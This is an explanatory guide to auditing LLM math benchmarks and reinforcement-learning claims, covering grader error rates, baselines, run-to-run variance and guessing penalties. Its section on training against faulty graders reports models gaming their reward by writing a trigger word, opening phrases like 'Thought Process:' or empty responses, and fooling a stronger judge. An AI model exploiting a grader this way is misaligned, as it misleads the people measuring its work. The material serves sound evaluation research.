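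The 3/*n* rule used earlier for answer keys also applies to graders. If none of the 100 rejected answers in the example had turned out to be correct, the 95% upper limit would still be about 3%. About 11 of the 380 rejected answers could then be correct, which would add 1.1 points to the score. The standard error formula would misleadingly give zero for this part of the uncertainty, so an evaluator should use the 3/*n* limit instead.

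*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, which discusses the same rule for drug trials, adds that readers should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for problems. Markers who only glance at final answers may miss errors and report none in 100.

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas and software that evaluators can use before they start to calculate how many human marks a study needs, given the number of automatic judgements available. If they only need to know whether a failure rate is below some limit, they can use the test in *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026), which adjusts the passing threshold for the judge's errors and for the uncertainty in measuring them.

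### Why disputed answers are not enough

Re-marking only the answers on which two graders disagree is a good way to find errors, but it gives a biased estimate of how common they are. The error rate among disputed answers overstates the rate for the whole benchmark, while assuming that all undisputed verdicts are right makes the estimate too low.

The FDA guidance illustrates the second problem by comparing a new medical test with an older one. The two tests give different results for nine of 220 people. A definitive test shows that 51 people have the condition and that the new test missed seven of them, or 14%. An investigator who used the definitive test only on those nine people would find just one of the seven misses, because the older test also missed the other six. The new test would appear to have missed 1 of 46 people, or 2%.

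The FDA therefore advises also checking a random sample of the cases on which the graders agree. Suppose two graders disagree on 80 of 1,000 answers. The evaluator re-marks all 80, plus a random 100 of the other 920. If both graders were wrong about three of those 100, there are probably about 28 such errors among the 920. The true number could be from roughly 10 to 80, so the evaluator may need to check more agreed answers than disputed ones.

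### Constructed test cases

Before paying for an audit, an evaluator can give the grader responses written so that the right verdict is already known. For the triangle problem with the answer 14 + 7√2, a few cases might be:

| Response | Right verdict | Fault that a wrong verdict would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| 7(2 + √2) | Accept | The grader doesn't recognise equivalent expressions |
| 15 + 7√2 | Reject | The grader allows too large a difference |
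| 12 + 9√2 in the box, after 14 + 7√2 in the text | Reject | The grader gives credit for an answer that the model abandoned |
| "Let me solve this step by step", with no answer | Reject | The grader accepts responses with no mathematical content |

A program can generate hundreds of similar cases from an answer key and rerun them whenever the grader changes. Xin used this method to find the checker that accepted large answers that were off by one.

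Evaluators can also test the whole scoring process. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), a study of changes in models' behaviour, includes a null test that compares two samples from the same model. Since the model hasn't changed, any difference beyond chance must come from the measurement. An evaluator can also test whether the process detects a real drop in accuracy by replacing 50 of 500 correct answers with wrong ones and checking that the score falls by ten points.

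Constructed cases can prove that a grader has a fault, but they can't establish how often the fault affects real answers. Failing 20% of the cases doesn't mean a grader has a 20% error rate on real answers, because the evaluator chose how many cases of each kind to include. The FDA guidance makes the same distinction for medical tests, where specificity refers only to people for whom the test is intended.

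A perfect result is also limited evidence, because planted mistakes are often easier to detect than natural ones and the test cases only cover faults their writers thought of. To correct the score, the evaluator still needs a random sample of the model's own answers.

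## Deciding whether a reported gain is real

An audit can correct one model's score, but a claim of progress compares two scores, and any difference in how the models were tested can create a gap between them. Suppose a developer reports that a new training method raised a model's MATH-500 score from 60% to 70%. Readers can credit the method with those ten points only if the models trained with and without it attempted the same problems, with the same answer key and grader and equally suitable settings, and the gap is too large to be luck.

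### The same problems and the same grader

A new version of a benchmark can produce a gain by itself. On the corrected version of Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini 3 Pro scored 48.2% and GPT-5.2 scored 43.3%, a lead of 4.9 points. The lead would appear to be almost 15 points if Gemini 3 Pro's score were compared with the 33.4% that GPT-5.2 scored on the original version. The jump in FrontierMath scores between its two versions needs the same caution. An evaluator should run the older model on the new version. If that model is no longer available but its answers are, the evaluator can compare the two models on the problems whose wording and answer key stayed the same.

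Mixing graders has a similar effect. In *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation*, Qwen3-8B scored 78.15% on MATH-500 with the string checker that also checks boxed answers. After training to reason more briefly, it scored 93.00% with Math-Verify. A developer who copied the first figure from an earlier paper and measured the second would report a gain of about 15 points. When both models are graded with Math-Verify, the score falls by about three points after training. The mistake is easy to make because the published baselines for Qwen3 models, mostly between 70% and 80%, come from the string checker.

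The way a model is hosted can also change its score. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports an Epoch AI analysis in which the open-weight model GLM-4.6 took the same science test through 15 hosting companies. Its score was around 80% with some hosts and below 40% with others. Some hosts returned empty or truncated responses, or allowed shorter answers than they advertised.

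Using the same settings for every model can still be unfair. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each word, and the best value may be 0.6 for one model and 1.0 for another. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) found in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* that changing only the temperature could move a model's score by up to 15 points. They recommend finding the best settings for each model and using them on every benchmark.

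The evaluator should choose settings such as temperature using problems other than those used for the reported score, because the highest of several noisy scores is usually too high. Suppose a model's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 4.8 points, and an evaluator tries 11 temperatures that are in fact equally good. On average, the highest of the 11 scores will be about 7.6 points too high.

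### Whether the gap could be luck

When two models attempt the same problems, the gap between their scores depends only on the problems that exactly one of them solves. Suppose an old model solves 400 of 500 problems and a new one solves 410. If the new model alone solves 30 and the old model alone solves 20, the gain is two percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about ±2.8 points, so chance could explain it. An evaluator who knew only the two totals would have to treat the results as independent, which would widen the interval to about ±4.9 points. Publishing the result for each problem lets readers make the more precise comparison. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) recommends using statistical methods to compare models.

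A model's score also varies by chance from run to run. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models 20 times each on AIME 2024, AMC 2023 (40 problems from another competition) and MATH-500. On the 30 AIME problems, where one more correct answer adds 3.3 points, a model's score could vary by up to 15 points between runs. Moving one model to a different computer cluster changed its AIME score by up to 8 points, even when the researchers averaged several runs. They recommend at least ten runs on small benchmarks.

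They then re-tested models whose developers had reported gains from reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model writes several answers to each problem, a grader marks them, and the model becomes more likely to produce answers like the ones that earned a reward. The first group of models all started from a small DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters. These are some of the average scores:

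| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.7% | 22.3% | 84.9% |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9% | 21.3% | 85.1% |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7% | 24.7% | 84.2% |
| STILL-3 | 34.7% | 24.0% | 86.6% |
| FastCuRL | 36.3% | 27.0% | 87.9% |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0% | 30.3% | 87.8% |

The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on AIME and two other tests, but the researchers who re-tested the models found no significant improvement. DeepScaleR was the only model in the group they judged clearly better than the starting model across the benchmarks.

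Their verdict on some of the others may be too harsh. They point out that the improvements on AIME 2024 all lie within the range of the starting model's individual runs, but an average of ten runs varies only about a third as much as a single run. STILL-3's lead of 6.0 points is hard to explain by run-to-run variation alone, since the 95% interval for the difference is about ±5 points. That interval applies only to these 30 problems, though, and on AIME 2025 the lead was 1.7 points.

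Reinforcement learning did more for models that had received less training beforehand. One method, Oat-Zero, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 64.3% to 79.4% on MATH-500 and from 20.7% to 28.0% on AIME 2024, but only from 8.7% to 8.8% on AIME 2025. Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret this as overfitting, meaning that the training helped on familiar tests but not on new ones. Qwen's instruction-trained version of the model scored 82.9% on MATH-500, so comparing Oat-Zero only with the model it started from would leave out a stronger alternative.

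Some gains passed the same checks. OpenThinker, a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained to imitate a stronger model's solutions, scored 30.5% on AIME 2024 and 26.0% on AIME 2025, while Qwen's instruction-trained version scored 12.3% and 7.3%. All of these models are small and date from early 2025 or before, so the results are weak evidence of how well reinforcement learning works today. They do show that a score from one run on 30 problems can be wrong by a large amount.

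### Weak baselines

A developer can also exaggerate a gain by testing the starting model badly. The best-known dispute about this concerns *Spurious Rewards* (2025), in which Shao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward. Some of these rewards carried no information about the right answer, yet the model's MATH-500 score rose every time. It rose by 21.4 points even when a random number generator decided which answers to reward.

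Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025), in *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including this one. They found that the papers had substantially understated how good the models were before training. Shao and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B a starting score of 49.4%, while Hochlehnert and colleagues had measured 64.3% on the same benchmark. The choice of baseline makes a large difference to the gains:

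| What earned the reward | Score after training | Gain over 49.4% | Gain over 64.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 78.5% | +29.1 | +14.2 |
| The model's most common answer | 76.5% | +27.1 | +12.2 |
| A particular wrong answer | 73.5% | +24.1 | +9.2 |
| Chance | 70.8% | +21.4 | +6.5 |
| Any answer in a box | 63.2% | +13.8 | −1.1 |

The last column probably understates the gains, because it replaces only the score before training. Better settings might have raised the trained models' scores too. A fair test would run both the starting model and the trained models with the same improved settings, which requires access to the trained models. Chandak and colleagues ask developers to release them, along with their responses to every problem.

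Shao and colleagues themselves provide some of the strongest evidence that the baseline was weak. They tested the untrained model with five prompts:

| Prompt | MATH-500 score | Responses with a readable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | 49.4% | 78.9% |
| "Math Problem:" before the question | 55.8% | 72.1% |
| Prompt used by Hochlehnert and colleagues | 61.6% | 93.1% |
| Prompt from SimpleRL-Zoo, another training project | 63.2% | 85.4% |
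| Meaningless placeholder text | 68.8% | 84.1% |

"Lorem ipsum" is the imitation Latin that designers use as placeholder text. Putting it before each question raised the score by 19.4 points without any training, nearly as much as training with random rewards did. Other random text did not always help.

*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, by the Spurious Rewards team, describes the main findings as robust across prompts and links to the team's models and code. In the full paper, models trained with three of the prompts started at different scores but ended at similar ones. This supports the claim that training changed the models' behaviour, but it also means that the size of the gain depends heavily on the baseline prompt. In the February 2026 version of the paper, Shao and colleagues now agree with their critics that gains from random rewards do not reflect genuine improvements in capability.

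Researchers still dispute why random rewards help. Shao and colleagues noticed that Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes Python code in its reasoning, although it can't run the code. It was right 60.9% of the time when it wrote code and 28.0% when it didn't. Training with random rewards raised the share of responses with code from 65% to about 95%. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, that shift alone would have added about ten percentage points, roughly half the gain.

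They attribute the shift to clipping, a rule in the training method that limits how far each update can change the model. Clipping, they say, also strengthens habits the model already has. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found a similar drift in a much simpler setting. They used the same training method, GRPO, to train a model to choose between two equally good actions, and the model moved towards whichever action it had favoured at the start.

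Contamination may also be part of the explanation. Gupta and Joshi report that *Reasoning or Memorization?* found that, on problems the model could not have seen, only correct rewards produced stable gains. Shao and colleagues' gains from uninformative rewards also largely disappeared on AIME 2025. Other researchers argue that clipping is too weak to produce such gains and have found gains in models outside the Qwen family, so Gupta and Joshi leave the question open. An evaluator can still use a random reward as a control. If a new reward raises a Qwen model's MATH-500 score by 20 points, and a random reward does the same, the increase is not evidence that the new reward is useful.

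### Better mathematics or better formatting

One way to check whether a gain comes from formatting is to compare it with the change in the share of responses that have a readable answer. With the placeholder text in the table above, that share rose by only about five percentage points while the score rose by 19, so most of the gain must have come from something else, such as a different way of reasoning. By contrast, the score of the Qwen3 model that learned to reason briefly rose by 66 points with the strictest checker, although its accuracy hardly changed.

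The easiest test is to rescore both models' existing answers with a strict checker and a more flexible one. A gain that appears only with the strict checker comes mostly from formatting. Chandak and colleagues suggest another easy test, putting a few worked examples in the baseline model's prompt. If the examples raise its score as much as training did, the training was unnecessary for that gain.

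An evaluator can also read the answers to problems where the verdict changed. Suppose a new model gains 50 problems and loses 10, for a net gain of 40. If the old model's answers to 30 of the 50 were correct but in a form the checker couldn't read, only 20 of those gains are real. The 10 losses need the same inspection, because the checker may have rejected correct answers from the new model. If it wrongly rejected 4 of them, the real net gain is 20 − 6 = 14 problems.

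For a training method, the most informative control is a second training run that rewards only the format. In experiments by Shao and colleagues, rewarding any answer in a box raised the score by 13.8 points, compared with 29.1 points for rewarding correct answers. Part of the 13.8-point gain came from encouraging the model to reason in code rather than from better formatting. When the researchers also withheld the reward from responses containing the word "python", the format reward stopped improving the model.

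A gain from formatting has some value to people whose software needs answers in a fixed form, but it is misleading for a developer to present it as an improvement in reasoning.

### Training against a faulty grader

In reinforcement learning, the grader's mistakes affect the model itself as well as its score. Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that the kind of mistake matters more than how often mistakes occur.

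Random grading mistakes partly cancel out during training. Suppose the grader gives the wrong verdict 40% of the time, regardless of the answer. A correct answer is then rewarded 60% of the time and a wrong answer 40% of the time, so training still pushes the model towards correct answers, but only a fifth as strongly as with a perfect grader. This fifth is 1 − *f* − *r*, the same factor that shrinks gaps between reported scores. At a 50% error rate, correct and wrong answers are rewarded equally often, so the model learns nothing from the reward.

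Grading errors that depend on the response are more dangerous because the model can learn to cause them. Suppose a grader accepts any response that contains a certain word. A model that can solve half the problems gets a reward on half of them by solving them, but it can get a reward on all of them by writing the word. Once the model has written the word by chance often enough, training reinforces writing it instead of solving the problems.

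Gupta and Joshi cite two experiments that show the contrast:

| Fault in the grader | Accuracy with a sound grader | Accuracy with the faulty grader |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed verdicts on 40% of the training questions | 75.85% | 72.02% |
| Accepted any response containing "python" | 85.6% | 0.6% |

In the first experiment, Qwen2.5-7B started at 4.82% on MATH-500, so it made nearly all of its progress despite the reversed verdicts. Random rewards can raise some Qwen models' MATH-500 scores, but this model did not learn when the researchers reversed the verdicts on 50% of the questions, which suggests that its progress came from the remaining correct verdicts. The second experiment used simple arithmetic tasks and a loophole that the researchers had built in deliberately. The model received a high reward while almost all its answers were wrong.

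Both results have exceptions. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the verdicts on only 30% of the questions were reversed. In another study, reversing the verdicts on 10% of individual responses, instead of on whole questions, lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points. A loophole does harm only if using it earns enough reward for the model to learn it. When the grader accepted the trigger only half the time, the model did not learn to use it.

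Models also learn to exploit loopholes that nobody planted. One model judge tended to accept responses that began with a typical opening phrase, and 94% of the outputs from a model trained against it consisted of "Thought Process:". In another study, 5 of 10 training runs on MATH collapsed, mostly because the model learned to give empty responses, which the judge accepted. The false rejections typical of rule-based checkers are less harmful. They slow learning and can lower final accuracy, or they teach the model to write in the format the checker recognises.

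A developer who reports training reward as evidence of progress may be measuring how well the model has learned to produce answers the grader accepts, whether or not they are correct. If the grader's false acceptance rate rises during training, the reward rises even if the model's true accuracy stays the same. The final evaluation should therefore use a grader and problems that were not used in training.

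The second grader should also make different mistakes from the first. Another model judge may not be enough, since different judges tend to miss the same errors. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a model trained against one judge also learned to fool the stronger judge that the researchers used as their standard. The written responses in that study had no answer key, so the risk should be smaller when the judge only compares answers. For final-answer problems, a rule-based checker is a good independent check on a model judge. For proofs, people need to read a random sample.

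Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring the training grader's error rates on the model's own answers at the start and end of training. If the false acceptance rate has risen, the developer can estimate how much of the reward was undeserved. They also warn that the evidence is narrow, because 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

### Scoring that rewards guessing

A model can also raise its score by guessing more often. Most final-answer benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know," so wrong guesses aren't penalized. A model that always guesses will outscore an equally capable model that sometimes answers "I don't know."

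Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this scoring encourages models to state falsehoods confidently. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold *t*, and taking away *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A correct answer still earns one point, and "I don't know" earns zero. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is:

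*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points:

| Probability of being right | Expected score for answering |
|---|---|
| 50% | −1.0 |
| 60% | −0.6 |
| 75% | 0 |
| 80% | +0.2 |
| 95% | +0.8 |

Guessing at random on the olympiad problem about whether Alice or Bob wins has an expected score of −1, so a model with no basis for choosing should abstain. First Proof also discourages guessing by giving negative marks for incorrect solutions.

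Penalizing wrong answers can reverse a ranking. Suppose model A answers all 100 problems and gets 60 right, while model B gets 58 right and 12 wrong and declines to answer 30. If only correct answers count, A leads 60 to 58. If each wrong answer also loses three points, A scores 60 − 120 = −60 and B scores 58 − 36 = 22.

In this example, A solved more problems, so someone who wants to know which model is better at mathematics could reasonably prefer the ordinary score. The penalised score combines mathematical ability with the ability to judge one's own answers, so a change in the score doesn't show which ability changed. Reporting the shares of correct, wrong and declined answers separately avoids this problem. Readers can also use those shares to calculate the score for any penalty, although the model might have declined more or fewer problems if told of a different penalty.

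The right threshold also depends on the use. When a proof assistant checks every attempt, a wrong attempt wastes only computing time, so discouraging the model from trying would be a mistake. An engineer who can't check a calculation may want a threshold well above 75%. A benchmark designer has to pick one value for everyone, and can't fairly apply a penalty to old answers if the models weren't warned of it.

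A benchmark that penalizes wrong answers also needs a more accurate grader than one that doesn't, because each wrongly rejected answer lowers the score more. At *t* = 0.75, the model gets −3 instead of +1 when the grader rejects a correct answer. Grading errors also change how sure the model must be before answering raises its expected score. If the model is correct with probability *p*, and the grader accepts wrong answers at rate *f* and rejects correct ones at rate *r*, the grader accepts the answer with probability *f* + (1 − *f* − *r*) × *p*. Answering raises the expected score only if this probability exceeds *t*. With the rule-based checker that rejected 10.4% of correct MATH-500 answers and accepted no wrong ones, the model needs to be about 84% sure instead of 75%.

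### What a report should state

A reader can judge a claimed gain only if the developer publishes enough detail to repeat the comparison. Much of the following comes from the recommendations of Hochlehnert and colleagues and of Gupta and Joshi:

| Subject | What to state |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | The exact version, any problems corrected or removed, and whether the problems are newer than the models |
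| Grader | Its name, version and extraction settings, the prompt for a model judge, and the grader used in training if there was one |
| Grading errors | False acceptance and false rejection rates for each model, from a blind audit, with confidence intervals |
| Uncertainty | The number of problems and runs, and a confidence interval for the gain itself |
| Baseline | A new score for the older model with the same grader and its own best settings, next to the highest score published elsewhere |
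| Outputs | Every response and verdict, for both models |

For a new training method, Gupta and Joshi would also want to see results from more than one model family, as well as control runs that use random rewards or rewards for format alone.

If a developer can do only one of these things, releasing the outputs is probably the most useful. Other people can then apply a different grader, audit a sample and count the problems on which the models differ. Readers can also often spot a badly run baseline, because they will notice responses that stop halfway or put the answer in the wrong place. Epoch AI publishes task definitions for several of the benchmarks it runs and lets readers open the log of a model's responses. Releasing outputs is harder for private benchmarks, since the responses can give away the problems.

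Outside reviewers can check the benchmark. In October 2026, Epoch AI launched Benchmark Reviews, an auditing programme meant to provide consistent information on the quality of AI benchmarks. Readers can filter its directory by verdict: verified, flawed or not enough information. The third verdict is useful because it separates benchmarks that nobody can check from those that have passed a check. A favourable verdict doesn't validate every score on a benchmark, since a developer can still use a weak baseline or an unsuitable grader. Epoch AI built FrontierMath, so an outside check of that benchmark would have to come from another organisation.
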